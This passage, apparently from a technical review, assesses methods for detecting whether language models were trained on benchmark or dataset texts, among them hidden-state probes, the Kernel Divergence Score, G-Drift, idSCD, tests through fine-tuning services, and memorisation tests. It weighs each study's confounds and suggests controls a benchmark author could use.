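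They also built ArxivMIA, a new collection of abstracts from scientific papers. Its 1,000 members come from RedPajama, a public corpus that TinyLLaMA and OpenLLaMA were trained on, and its 1,000 non-members are abstracts from 2024 or later. The collection has 800 abstracts in computer science and 1,200 in mathematics. The table compares the probe with the best of six other tests, including Min-K% Prob.

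| Model and collection | Best other test (AUC) | Probe trained on real texts | Probe trained on ChatGPT's texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B, WikiMIA | 0.655 | 0.698 | 0.694 |
| OPT 6.7B, WikiMIA | 0.658 | 0.681 | 0.662 |
| TinyLLaMA 1.1B, ArxivMIA | 0.548 | 0.571 | 0.592 |
| OpenLLaMA 13B, ArxivMIA | 0.559 | 0.600 | 0.603 |

The probe outperforms the other tests in every comparison, but only slightly. At a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of non-members, it identified only 7% to 9% of ArxivMIA's members. Part of its advantage comes from the template. Without one, the probe's AUC on TinyLLaMA was 0.543, slightly below that of the best other test. The 0.592 in the table comes from the best of eight template wordings.

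Both collections separate members from non-members by date, and in ArxivMIA the two groups clearly differ in more than membership. A plain loss test on TinyLLaMA had an AUC of 0.451, so the model tended to predict the new abstracts better than the ones it had trained on. This is unlikely to be chance, since the standard error is about 0.014 with about 800 abstracts in each test group. A probe trained on random halves could still benefit from such a difference. For example, if the direction it found partly measures how familiar a subject is, abstracts on new subjects would get lower scores whether or not the model had seen them.

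Liu and colleagues also ran a test without a date split. They used a 1.4-billion-parameter model that other researchers had trained on a corpus to which they had added benchmark questions. The probe's AUC was 0.540 for PubMedQA, whose questions had been added once, and 0.519 for CommonsenseQA, whose questions had been added twice. The CommonsenseQA result could easily be chance. The PubMedQA result is nearly three standard errors above chance, but another test had an AUC of 0.461 on the same questions, almost as far from 0.5 in the wrong direction, so the added PubMedQA questions and those left out may not have been perfectly matched.

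The paper acknowledges that a tester needs new training texts for each domain. On the scientific abstracts, a TinyLLaMA probe trained on Wikipedia texts had an AUC of 0.518, compared with 0.571 for one trained on abstracts. On the Wikipedia texts, the AUC fell only slightly, from 0.743 for the probe trained on Wikipedia to 0.732 for the one trained on abstracts. For the mathematics benchmark, the author would have to write new questions or set aside some of the unpublished ones to train the probe.

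### Classifiers trained on labelled collections

It is simpler to skip the proxy and train the classifier on part of a published collection that is already labeled. In *LUMIA*, Ibanez-Lissen, Gonzalez-Manzano and colleagues (2024) average the hidden states over all the tokens in a text and train a separate classifier at every layer to see where membership is easiest to detect. They call these classifiers linear probes, although the classifiers are small neural networks. They train on 80% of a collection, test on the rest, and report the layer with the highest AUC.

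In *Neural Breadcrumbs*, Makhija, Arivazhagan and colleagues (2026) train a classifier on summaries of the model's internal activity instead of on the hidden states themselves. For Pythia 1B, they compute 2,085 features of each text, such as how far a token's hidden state moves from one layer to the next, ‖h⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾ − h⁽ˡ⁾‖, and how much the model's confidence varies along the text. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, then classifies the text. They report an average AUC of 0.85 on popular benchmarks.

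*AttenMIA* (Zaree, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2026) uses attention weights, the numbers that determine how much each token draws on every earlier one. Some of its features measure how the pattern of weights changes between neighbouring layers. Others measure how it changes when the tester drops tokens, replaces them or puts unrelated text in front. A small neural network classifies the text from these features.

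All three papers report results on WikiMIA, which is split by date, and on MIMIR, which is not. Duan and colleagues made MIMIR from the Pile, taking members from its training set and non-members from its test set.

| Method | WikiMIA (AUC) | MIMIR (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| LUMIA | 0.99 | 0.57 to 0.60 on six kinds of text, 0.77 on code (Pythia 12B) |
| Neural Breadcrumbs | 0.79 to 0.94 | 0.59 to 0.90 |
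| AttenMIA | 0.87 to 0.997 | 0.83 to 0.87 on average |

The scores in the WikiMIA column are not evidence that these methods detect membership, because a blind classifier reaches an AUC of 0.987 on WikiMIA, as Ibanez-Lissen and colleagues report. These methods are also more likely than the proxy method to detect date instead of membership, because they train on labels that coincide with date. LUMIA beats the blind classifiers by more on some other date-split collections. On arXiv papers a month apart, for example, it scores 0.93 to their 0.684. Some of that gap could come from memorization, but it could also arise partly because hidden states represent a paper's subject much better than a list of words does.

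LUMIA's AUCs on MIMIR, 0.57 to 0.60, are close to the earlier results of Duan and colleagues. They may be slightly too high, because picking the best of several dozen layers after seeing the test scores favours layers that scored well by chance. MIMIR also comes in versions that keep only non-members with little wording in common with the Pile. On the strictest of these, which uses the kind of filter Duan and colleagues warned against, LUMIA's AUC for medical papers rises from 0.58 to 0.98.

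AttenMIA's MIMIR results probably come from one of these filtered versions. In its table, a plain test of how well Pythia predicts each text has an AUC of 0.86 to 0.88 on mathematics problems. In LUMIA's table, a similar test scores 0.485 on the standard version and 0.921 on the strictest one. Zaree and colleagues also tested versions of Pythia trained on a copy of the Pile without duplicates, and the AUC changed by no more than about 0.02. Repeated texts leave a stronger trace in a model, so removing duplicates should have lowered a score that depended on memory. A difference between the texts in the training data and those outside it would explain why the score did not fall. Zaree and colleagues instead conclude that removing duplicates is a weak defence against membership tests.

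One of their experiments links the score to memory more directly. They had GPT-2 continue 14,000 short passages from the web and compared its text with the real continuations. Among the 1,000 closest and 1,000 least close matches, the AttenMIA score correlated with similarity to the original at 0.48, compared with 0.32 for the best other measure. But leaving out the middle cases inflates such correlations. Also, one of the two examples they print is an alphabetical list of countries, which a model can continue without remembering any particular page.

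### The high scores on MIMIR

The results in "Neural Breadcrumbs" are harder to dismiss. Makhija and colleagues used the standard version of MIMIR, on which ordinary loss-based tests have an AUC close to 0.5 for encyclopedia articles, medical papers and forum posts. On the same texts, their classifier had an AUC of 0.81 to 0.89 for the three larger Pythia models. MIMIR also includes altered copies of its members, with about 15% of the words replaced by a language model. The classifier flagged only 13% to 27% of these copies as members, whereas a classifier that had learned only topics should have flagged most of them. But odd substitutions change a model's confidence in any text, and many of the classifier's features measure confidence, so it may have been reacting to the substitutions.

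The strongest reason for doubt is the result for the original LLaMA, which serves as an accidental control. MIMIR's labels describe membership for models trained on the Pile, such as Pythia and GPT-Neo, but Meta built LLaMA's corpus from other sources, including a web crawl. The crawl may have contained some of the same pages, but it would not have followed the Pile's division into training and test sets, so the two groups should look alike for LLaMA. Yet the classifier separated them with an AUC of 0.80 on medical papers and 0.85 on posts from Hacker News, a technology forum. For GPT-Neo 1.3B, which did train on the members, the AUCs were only 0.66 and 0.71.

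The classifier must have used some other difference for LLaMA, either in the texts or in how the researchers processed them, and it probably used the same one for Pythia. The paper reports no shuffled-label test or text-only classifier, either of which might have helped locate the problem. The scores are also suspiciously high. LiRA, with 128 reference models, reached only 0.553 on a model of about a billion parameters. Hidden states could in principle do better than LiRA, which uses only losses, but a jump to 0.89 would be surprising.

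### Probes that detect a text's period

*The Attribution Blind Spot* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) shows how a probe can pass several sensible checks and still measure something other than membership. The researchers wanted to know whether a model given a document relies on the text in the prompt or on its memory of the document. They recorded the last token's hidden state with and without the document in the prompt, and trained a classifier on the difference. On 250 WikiMIA passages, the classifier's AUC ranged from 0.71 to 0.95 across nine versions of Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5.

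The paper dates the members to before March 2017 and the non-members to after February 2018. The models all came out in 2024, so their developers probably trained them on both groups. That would still be likely if the non-members were from 2023, as in the original collection. If the models were trained on both groups, the classifier was detecting when a text was written, or something correlated with that, rather than whether the model had been trained on it.

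The checks did not reveal the difference in period. Shuffling the labels lowered the AUC to 0.50. Choosing non-members on topics closer to those of the members changed the original AUC by no more than about 0.06 in any of the three models tested. This second check can expose a probe that depends on topic. For Mistral, it lowered the AUC of a simpler score, based only on the distance between the two hidden states, from 0.929 to 0.580. But choosing similar topics does not remove a difference in period.

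On Wikipedia texts from MIMIR, where the two groups come from the same source and period, the AUC was 0.48 to 0.55. Yu and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the groups. A simpler explanation is that the groups were well matched and none of these models followed the Pile's split, so the classifier had no difference to detect.

The layer at which a probe works best also doesn't show whether the probe is detecting memory of the training data. Makhija and colleagues found the strongest signal in the middle layers, and suggest that this is where a model recognises familiar text. Zaree and colleagues found some signal in every layer of Pythia 1.4B, and the most when they combined all 24. In small samples, Yu and colleagues found the peak at layer 10 of 28 in one Qwen model, layer 18 of 32 in Mistral and layer 28 of 32 in Llama. Braun trained probes to separate two groups of non-members,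 which differed in their text but not in membership, and in one case the accuracy varied by 29 percentage points between layers. A peak in the middle layers can therefore appear even when the model has no memory of the texts.

### Three checks on a probe

To check the procedure, the tester shuffles the "member" and "non-member" labels at random and repeats every step, including the choice of layer. The AUC on held-out texts should be about 0.5. A higher AUC means that the procedure itself creates a signal, for example by picking the best layer on the test texts. This check doesn't catch a probe that detects a text's period instead of its membership, because shuffling removes the labels' link with both.

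The tester also trains the same probe on a control model's hidden states. Suppose the probe separates published from unpublished questions with an AUC of 0.70 on gpt-oss and 0.69 on a model older than the benchmark. The older model can't have been trained on the published questions, so the two sets of questions must themselves differ.

Subtracting a text-only classifier's accuracy from the probe's can be unreliable for this purpose. In Braun's simulation with no contamination, the test gave a false alarm 3% of the time when the text-only classifier used 96 features and 99% of the time when it used 1,200. With more features to fit and the same number of texts, the classifier did worse, which made the probe look better by comparison.

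A probe that has learned the vocabulary of one subject should fail on a new domain, while one that detects a general sign of familiarity should still work. The new domain needs its own matched groups. When Liu and colleagues moved a probe from ArxivMIA to WikiMIA, it kept nearly all of its accuracy, but both collections are split by date, so the probe may have relied on date differences in both.

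| What the probe detects | Shuffled labels | Control model | New, matched domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| An error in the procedure, such as picking the layer on the test texts | Above 0.5 | Above 0.5 | About 0.5 |
| Topic or period | About 0.5 | Above 0.5 | About 0.5 |
| Membership | About 0.5 | About 0.5 | Above 0.5 if the trace is similar in both domains |

As a further check, Braun splits the non-members at random into two groups and runs the whole test on them, which should find nothing. Braun applied a strict protocol to Pythia and to the deliberately contaminated model and found no contamination in any of the well-matched comparisons. One result looked significant at first (p = 0.0075), but p rose to 0.0745 once Braun allowed for the uncertainty in the baseline. These null results come from one protocol with limited sensitivity, so they leave open whether models carry a general sign of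 familiarity.

Better test collections should make such questions easier to answer. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) provides one for the OLMo 2 models, whose training data is public, and covers pretraining and later training stages. One version matches members and non-members on text quality, period and wording, while the other has no such matching. Comparing a probe's scores on the two would show how much of its apparent success comes from mismatched texts.

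### Applying a probe to a closed model

An author who withheld a random half of the benchmark's questions can test an open model without a proxy. The author records the model's hidden states for the published and unpublished questions, trains a probe to tell the two groups apart using some questions from each, and tests it on the rest. If the AUC is above 0.5 by more than chance would explain, training on the published half is the most likely reason, because the two halves were alike before publication. With 500 questions in each half and every question tested once, the standard error of the AUC is about 0.02, so the test would miss a very small effect.

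This works for gpt-oss, but the fitted probe would be useless on GPT-6 Astra because the probe's weights apply to the numbers in gpt-oss's hidden states. Another model's hidden states may have a different length. Even at the same length, the 17th number in one model has no fixed relation to the 17th in the other, because each model develops its own arrangement during training. A tester could run the same texts through both models and fit a mapping between their hidden states, but this requires the closed model's hidden states, and anyone who had those could train a new probe on them directly.

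Makhija and colleagues write that commercial services increasingly expose a model's intermediate vectors, but none of the chat services from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic described above returns hidden states. The company or an auditor with access to the weights could still use the matched questions and the checks. A finding of no training on the dataset would be weaker evidence from the company than from an independent auditor. Braun warns that a developer can remove whatever a linear probe detects while leaving the model's behaviour, including an inflated benchmark score, largely intact.

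## Comparing embeddings with a second model trained on the dataset

A probe on hidden states needs labelled examples to learn to detect traces of training. A tester who has the weights can instead train a copy of the model on the dataset and measure how much the copy changes. If the developer already trained the model on the dataset, further training on it should change the copy little. Another option is to train a reference model on the dataset alone and check whether the inspected model resembles it.

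### The Kernel Divergence Score

Choi, Khanov and colleagues (2025), in *How Contaminated Is Your Benchmark?*, measure how training changes the distances between a dataset's texts. Their Kernel Divergence Score takes five steps:

1. Run all the texts through the model and record one vector Zᵢ for each, taken from the last layer and scaled to length 1.
2. Compute the similarity of every pair, Φᵢⱼ = exp(−γ‖Zᵢ − Zⱼ‖²). It is 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by γ.
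3. Fine-tune the model on the dataset for one pass.
4. Run the texts through the fine-tuned model and compute the new similarities, Φ′ᵢⱼ.
5. Combine the changes into one score:

S = −(1/E) Σ |Φᵢⱼ log(Φᵢⱼ / Φ′ᵢⱼ)|, where E = √(Σ Φᵢⱼ)

When γ is 1, each pair contributes its original similarity multiplied by the change in its squared distance, so pairs that started close together count more. Choi and colleagues expect the embeddings of unseen texts to move more, so they interpret a score nearer to zero as a sign of more contamination.

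Suppose a dataset has three texts, A, B and C. Fine-tuning barely moves their embeddings in the "seen" case and moves them a lot in the "unseen" case. The distances in this example are invented, and γ is 1.

| Pair | Squared distance before | Similarity before | Squared distance after, "seen" | Squared distance after, "unseen" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.50 | 0.607 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| A and C | 1.00 | 0.368 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
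| B and C | 1.00 | 0.368 | 0.96 | 0.70 |

The sums count each pair twice, once in each order. They also include each text paired with itself, which has a similarity of 1 and never changes. So E = √(3 + 2 × (0.607 + 0.368 + 0.368)) = 2.38, and the scores are:

Seen: −2 × (0.607 × 0.02 + 0.368 × 0.02 + 0.368 × 0.04) / 2.38 = −0.029

Unseen: −2 × (0.607 × 0.20 + 0.368 × 0.10 + 0.368 × 0.30) / 2.38 = −0.225

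The score for unseen texts is about eight times as far from zero as the score for seen texts, which is −0.029. But a score that close to zero would not prove that a developer had trained on the texts. Training changes a model less when the model already predicts a text well, and models predict plain, repetitive text well even if they have never seen it. A set of routine algebra exercises could therefore score close to zero on a model never trained on them.

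### Mixtures of seen and unseen texts

To check the score, Choi and colleagues mixed texts labelled seen and unseen in 21 proportions, from 0% to 100% seen, keeping the total number of texts fixed. On a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, the Spearman correlation between the score and the share of seen texts was 0.999 for WikiMIA, 0.997 for BookMIA and 0.975 for ArxivTection, a collection of scientific papers. Averaging the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts each text, gave an average correlation of 0.966 across the three collections, and Min-K% Prob gave 0.964.

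These correlations are less impressive than they look, because averaging over hundreds of texts makes even a weak difference between the groups easy to see. If a score separates individual seen and unseen texts with an AUC of only 0.58, its average over mixtures of 700 texts would have a correlation of about 0.92 with the share of seen texts. The difference may also come from something other than training. The researchers acknowledge that all three collections contain cues to the texts' dates. The share of texts that mention a recent year would probably also correlate strongly with the share of seen texts.

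They therefore repeated the test on training and validation texts from six parts of the Pile, where the two groups should be alike. The correlations ranged from 0.891 to 1.000 and averaged 0.944. This is better evidence, but mixtures drawn from the same two pools share many texts, so a chance difference between the pools can look like a smooth trend. However, chance would produce negative correlations as often as positive ones, so all six would be positive only about one time in 64.

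The paper does not say which model the researchers used for this test. If it was Mistral, the labels may be wrong, as they were for LLaMA, because Mistral's developer had no reason to follow the Pile's split. Any difference would then have to come from the texts.

### Sensitivity to settings and dataset size

The choice of similarity measure hardly affects the results. On WikiMIA, three alternatives to the formula above had correlations of at least 0.998. Values of γ from 0.001 to 1 gave a correlation of 0.999, but a value of 10 lowered it to 0.801.

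The fine-tuning settings matter more. The correlation of 0.999 came from one pass with an update after every four texts. Switching to what the paper calls batch gradient descent lowered the average correlation to 0.908, with a standard deviation of 0.18 across five runs. With four passes instead of one, the Spearman correlation was still 0.983, but the Pearson correlation, which measures how close the relationship is to a straight line, fell from 0.993 to 0.643. A tester should therefore fix these settings in advance.

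Random samples with the same share of seen texts also got different scores. On average, a sample's score differed from the mean by 14% on WikiMIA and 25% on ArxivTection.

Choi and colleagues then ranked 11 real benchmarks by their scores on each of 13 models. The benchmarks' average ranks closely follow the number of items they contain.

| Benchmark | Items | Average rank (1 = most contaminated) |
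|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.8 |
| MMLU, high school psychology | 544 | 2.7 |
| OpenBookQA | 500 | 3.5 |
| MMLU, professional psychology | 798 | 4.3 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 4.8 |
| MMLU, professional law | 1,101 | 5.1 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 6.5 |
| PIQA | 3,084 | 8.4 |
| BoolQ | 3,270 | 8.9 |
| MNLI | 9,815 | 9.6 |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 10.0 |

The Spearman correlation between benchmark size and average rank is about 0.98. One pass over a larger benchmark involves more updates, so the model changes more. The sum over pairs also grows faster than E, which the researchers included to limit the effect of size. This ranking is therefore not evidence that MATH-500 is contaminated, although it may well be.

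The mathematics benchmark's author should therefore compare sets of equal size. The author could fine-tune one copy of gpt-oss on 500 published questions and another on 500 unpublished ones, with identical settings, and compare the two scores. Running the same comparison on an older control model would show whether the published questions are easier to represent. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) reports that without a clean baseline, its test, which compares models' accuracy on original and paraphrased questions, would have found widespread false contamination on HellaSwag.

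### G-Drift

The Kernel Divergence Score gives one result for a whole dataset. Ranjan, Grover and colleagues (2026), in *G-Drift MIA*, test one text at a time by making the model slightly worse at predicting it. For a question and its answer, they record the loss on the answer's first token, the model's raw score for that token, and the projection of the hidden state h onto a fixed random direction v, which is h · v. They then change the parameters θ by one step that increases the loss L:

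θ′ = θ + η∇L, with η = 0.01

After the step, they record the same three numbers again, along with the distance the hidden state moved, ‖h′ − h‖. A logistic regression trained on labelled examples then uses the seven numbers to estimate whether the text is a member. They restore the original parameters before testing the next text.

The tests used versions of Llama, GPT-Neo and Gemma with 1 to 4 billion parameters. The models were fine-tuned on the member questions from three datasets, each with 500 members and 500 non-members. The method's AUC ranged from 0.90 to 0.9998, compared with 0.82 to 0.90 for Min-K% Prob.

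The non-members make these results hard to interpret. Some were questions with plausible but wrong answers, and others concerned events after the model's original training. A model that learned the capital of France in its original training will assign "Paris" a higher probability than "Lyon" even if it was never fine-tuned on either answer. The classifier may therefore be separating true answers from false ones, or old facts from new ones. Running it on the models before fine-tuning would have tested this, but the paper reports no such check.

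The gradient step also contributed little. When the researchers removed all measurements made after it, the AUC for Llama fell only from 0.960 to 0.950. They conclude that most of the information was already present before the step.

It is also unclear whether members should move more or less. On the WikiMIA questions, the projection moved less for members (0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1) than for non-members (0.51), but the hidden state as a whole moved slightly more (0.72 for members and 0.70 for non-members). The researchers also asked where the Eiffel Tower is, using three wordings. The projection moved by about 0.99 in a model trained on the fact and by 0.05 to 0.09 in one that was not. This comparison is fairer because it uses the same text for both models, but it covers only one fact. A classifier can learn the direction from labelled examples, but without them a tester would not know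 whether a large shift was evidence for or against membership.

### idSCD

*idSCD* (Gobeajă, Hodoroagă et al., 2026) uses a reference model trained only on the target dataset. The method applies to classifiers, such as a model that sorts sentences by emotion. The classifier stores a vector for each label and compares it with the hidden state of the text. It can learn accidental associations from its training data. If "Monday" occurs mostly in sad sentences in one dataset, a classifier trained on it may place the word close to the label "sad".

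The researchers record these associations in a table, with a row for each keyword and a column for each label. The entry for keyword u and label y is:

C(u, y) = cos(eᵤ, w_y) − the smallest such cosine for u across all labels

Here eᵤ is the hidden state for the keyword and w_y is the label's vector. If the cosine similarities of "Monday" to "sad", "happy" and "angry" are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2, subtracting the smallest gives 0.4, 0 and 0.1 as the keyword's row in a table. The tester builds one table for the inspected model and one for the reference model, then computes the Pearson correlation between their entries. A correlation above a chosen threshold counts as evidence that the inspected model was trained on the dataset.

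The experiments used Pythia-14M, a language model with only 14 million parameters, and three groups of datasets. In each group, the researchers trained one model on each dataset, one on all the datasets together, and one on each combination that left out a single dataset. This required 27 training configurations.

| Group | Datasets | Keyword overlap between datasets | AUC | Compared with the best other test |
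|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion | Four collections, with nine emotions as labels | 20% | 0.980 | About 8% higher |
| Medical | Five topic clusters from one collection of abstracts, with labels such as "methods" and "results" | 20% | 0.951 | More than 60% higher |
| Native language | Three collections of English by non-native speakers, labelled with the writer's first language | 15% | 0.911 | About 3% lower |

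In a preliminary check, the researchers subtracted the embedding table of a model trained without a dataset from that of the model trained on everything. The difference always resembled that dataset's own reference table most closely, giving an AUC of 1. An outsider could not normally do this, because it requires a second version of the inspected model. The AUCs in the results table come from the practical version, which compares only the inspected model with the reference.

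Much of the large gain on medical data probably comes from how the researchers built the datasets. They grouped the abstracts by topic, so each dataset had its own vocabulary, and they acknowledge that this favours a method based on keywords.

They attribute the weaker result on native-language data to the low keyword overlap. This is plausible, but three groups are too few to show it, since the group with the lowest overlap would also have the lowest AUC one time in three by chance. The gap to the best other test could also be due to chance. That AUC is computed from 18 member and 18 non-member scores, so its standard error is at least 0.05.

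A larger concern is that the tables may reveal the training data regardless of what the model learned. As the paper describes the procedure, the researchers extracted up to 5,000 keywords from each model's own training text and filled a keyword's row with zeros if it was not on that model's list. A model trained on a dataset would therefore tend to have more non-zero rows for that dataset's keywords. Correlating the keyword lists alone would show how much of the AUC comes from this. An auditor without the training text could not make the inspected model's list and would have to use the target dataset's keywords for both tables.

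### Related datasets, shared checkpoints and scale

A match between two tables may mean only that the inspected model was trained on a similar dataset. Gobeajă and colleagues split each emotion dataset into random halves and trained a new reference model on each half. Both halves produced essentially the same pattern of matches as the full dataset, and so did parts with very different proportions of each emotion. The researchers conclude that the table mainly reflects the kind of data rather than the particular examples. Each part reused its parent dataset's keyword list, which may have contributed to the similarity.

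This would make the method unsuitable for the mathematics benchmark. The published and unpublished questions would give nearly identical reference tables, so a model trained on the published half would match both. A model trained on another writer's olympiad problems might also match both tables, and semantic duplicates of benchmark questions are common in training data.

Tests that use token probabilities can have the same problem. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026) examined CoDeC in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*. CoDeC checks whether showing a model other examples from a dataset makes it less confident about the next one. In their tests on four parts of the Pile and four sizes of Pythia, CoDeC flagged both the training texts and the test texts every time.

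idSCD also requires the reference model to start from the same checkpoint, or saved set of parameters, as the inspected model. Otherwise, differences between the tables could come from earlier training. This limits what the test can detect. If the developer used the benchmark before that checkpoint, both models would already contain its trace, and the comparison would mainly reveal what the developer added afterwards. For GPT-6 Astra, the author has no checkpoint from any stage.

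The small classifiers in these experiments provide only weak evidence about large-scale pretraining. Each one trained for three passes as a language model and three more as a classifier, and the smallest dataset made up about 8% of its mixture. The mathematics benchmark would make up about one part in 100 million of a 10-trillion-token corpus. G-Drift's tests used larger models, but its member examples also came from recent fine-tuning. Choi and colleagues did apply their score to the pretraining of a 7-billion-parameter model, although the doubts about their labels remain.

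Later training can also remove a trace that was once detectable. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports an average AUC of 0.66 for a linear probe applied to a Qwen model fine-tuned on benchmark questions and answers. It also reports that the contamination became undetectable after reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers. Developers of commercial models commonly use reinforcement learning, so a dataset could have affected an earlier stage of training without leaving a measurable difference in the finished model.

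### Commercial fine-tuning services

OpenAI's fine-tuning service lets customers train a copy of a closed model on their own data, but it does not return the vectors from before and after training that these methods need. According to OpenAI, a completed job provides the name of the new model and files of results. Tessl's *fine tuning*, a guide to OpenAI's programming library, lists loss and token accuracy on the training and validation data as the measurements available for intermediate versions. Microsoft's *Create a fine-tuning job* describes a similar results file for validation data. None of these outputs includes hidden states, gradients or a classifier's label vectors.

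The losses might still support a different test. An author could submit published and unpublished questions as separate validation files and compare the model's loss on them near the start of training. This would be a likelihood test on pooled questions, so it would also need matched controls, and any training before the first measurement could affect the result.

Few outsiders can now try this comparison on OpenAI's models. OpenAI stopped accepting new fine-tuning customers on 7 May 2026 and excluded most inactive ones on 2 July. The remaining customers will be unable to start fine-tuning jobs from 6 January 2027. A customer wrote in the OpenAI forum discussion *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* that supervised fine-tuning was available only for versions of GPT-4.1. OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-4.1 and its fine-tuned copies on 14 January.

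Google offers a closer match, but only for text embeddings. Google Cloud's *Tune text embeddings* lists three models that customers can train on pairs of queries and documents, then deploy and query. The benchmark's author could embed the questions and answers with the original model, train a copy on the pairs, embed them again, and calculate a Kernel Divergence Score without seeing the weights. G-Drift wouldn't work here because it trains on one text at a time, and a tuning job must include at least nine queries. The service also doesn't provide the label vectors that idSCD uses.

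The author would have to choose the settings carefully, because Google's sample job runs 1,000 steps of 128 pairs each, or 128 passes over a benchmark of 1,000 pairs. If the service accepts a batch size of 4, one pass would take 250 steps. The author would also need to run a separate job of equal size on the unpublished pairs, and could no longer treat those questions as private after uploading them to Google.

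Choi and colleagues tested their score on models that generate text, so how well it works on these embedding models is unknown. Training on pairs is meant to pull questions and answers together, which may move familiar and unfamiliar texts in a different way. The three models are text-embedding-004, text-embedding-005 and text-multilingual-embedding-002. They do not include gemini-embedding-001, which Google Cloud's *Get text embeddings* gives as an example of its current service. A convincing result would therefore apply to one of these three models and would not show whether Google had trained a Gemini chat model on the benchmark.

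## Cross-checking against the model's text output

For a closed chat model such as GPT-6 Astra, the only direct evidence of what it was trained on is usually the text it writes, so the benchmark's author needs to check any result from an embedding service against the chat model's replies. The author should turn off web search first so the model can't look up the questions.

### Reproducing rows and passages

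The most demanding test is to ask the model to reproduce entries from the dataset. Di Palma, Merra and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Memorize Recommendation Datasets?*, tried this on MovieLens-1M, a public dataset with 3,883 films, 6,040 users and a million ratings that researchers use to test recommendation software. They told nine GPT and Llama models to act as the dataset, showed them a few example rows, then gave a film's ID number and asked for its title. GPT-4o returned the exact title for 80.76% of the films, GPT-3.5 Turbo for 60.47% and Llama 3.1 405B for 15.09%.

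The ID numbers are arbitrary, so a model can't work them out from general knowledge of films. GPT-4o's result is therefore strong evidence that its training data contained the list of numbers and titles, though the list may have come from a tutorial or a code repository instead of the original file. GPT-4o recovered 89% of the titles in the most popular fifth of the films and 64% in the least popular fifth, although each film has only one line in the file. The model may have seen the popular films' numbers on other pages too, or familiar titles may be easier to learn.

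The results for users and ratings are less convincing. GPT-4o recovered 16.52% of the user profiles and 9.37% of the interactions, which were tested by having the model name the next film in a user's history. Llama 3.2 1B recovered only 1.93% of the titles but 10.98% of the profiles and 6.49% of the interactions. It would be surprising if such a small model had memorised the age, occupation and zip code of more than 600 users but only 75 film titles. Guessing or lenient scoring may explain part of this. The study had no control dataset, but scoring the same answers against a shuffled copy of the table would have shown how many matches arise by chance.

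Di Palma and colleagues also found that models that had memorised more tended to recommend films better. GPT-4o's first recommendation was a hit for 28% of users, compared with 4% for the best conventional system. But memorisation doesn't fully explain the results, because Llama 3.3 70B did better than Llama 3.1 405B (23% against 20%) even though it recovered only half as many titles.

The mathematics benchmark's author could give the model the first half of each question and ask for the rest. An ending such as "Find the value of x" would often match by chance, so the author would have to run the same test on the unpublished questions for comparison.

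### Filling in words that are hard to guess

One way to reduce lucky matches is to ask only for words that the surrounding text does not give away. Ravichander, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Guided Identification of Training Data Imprint in (Proprietary) Large Language Models*, find these words with BERT, a small language model, by computing each word's surprisal:

I(w) = −log P(w | context)

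A word's surprisal is 6.9 if BERT gives it a probability of 1 in 1,000, and 0.7 if the probability is 1 in 2. The researchers hide one high-surprisal word at a time and ask the model under test to fill it in. They count a passage as memorised if the model restores at least two hidden words.

BookMIA contains passages from famous older books and from 2023 books. In one version of the hidden-word test on GPT-4, 82.6% of the flagged passages came from the older books, and the test caught 63.9% of all the passages from those books. A test based on GPT-4's continuations of the same passages had a precision of only 56.8%, compared with about 50% for guessing. Half of the passages came from the older books, so the hidden-word figures imply a false-positive rate of about 13%. At the same detection and false-positive rates, if only one passage in ten came from the training data, about 35% of the flags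 would be correct.

The main confound is that a model can fill in the missing word without having been trained on the passage. One of the printed examples hides "Silmarils" in a sentence about Morgoth, which a model could complete from a plot summary of Tolkien's *The Silmarillion*. Training data contains far more about famous books than about new ones. The same problem arises with benchmarks. On ARC, a set of school science questions, GPT-4 restored 7 of 51 hard words and GPT-3.5 restored 3 of 50, which the researchers call slight evidence of contamination. But the words GPT-4 restored include "photosynthesis" and the name of an acid that reacts with zinc, both standard school science.

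To reduce this problem, the ARC figures already exclude any word that smaller models can also fill in. Ravichander and colleagues tested this filter by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions published after the model's training cutoff. The model restored 6.59% of the words that passed the filter before fine-tuning and 84.82% afterwards. With an earlier method, in which ChatGPT chooses the words to hide, the rate rose from 38.84% to 88.84%. The words that pass the filter are more useful because an uncontaminated model rarely gets them right. However, as in other fine-tuning tests, fine-tuning probably left a much stronger trace than pretraining would.

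In a mathematics benchmark, the best words to hide are arbitrary names and numbers. If a question begins "Mira has 47 stamps", the benchmark's author would have to check that the 47 can't be worked out from the rest of the question. The author would then compare the success rates on published and unpublished questions.

### Picking the original from paraphrases

Recognising a text is easier than producing it. *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data* (Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss, 2025) used a multiple-choice test called DE-COP to investigate whether OpenAI had trained on 34 technical books from O'Reilly Media, which Tim O'Reilly founded. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote three paraphrases of each paragraph. The model under test then had to pick the original from the four versions in all 24 possible orders, so that a preference for option A could not affect the result. The researchers averaged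 the success rates for each book and compared books published before the model's training cutoff with books published after it.

For text behind O'Reilly's paywall, the AUC was 0.82 for GPT-4o, 0.56 for GPT-4o mini and 0.54 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The researchers conclude that OpenAI probably trained GPT-4o on paywalled books. They suggest LibGen, a pirate library that held all 34 books, as one possible source.

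The figure for GPT-4o depends on only five control books, those published after its cutoff, compared with 19 from before it. The 95% confidence interval for the AUC runs from 0.60 to 0.96. On free preview text from the same books, the AUC was 0.64, with an interval of 0.36 to 0.93, so the apparent difference between paywalled and free text could easily be chance. The reported AUC for single paragraphs is also 0.64, but its interval of 0.63 to 0.66 is too narrow because the calculation treats thousands of paragraphs as independent evidence when all the newer ones come from the same five books.

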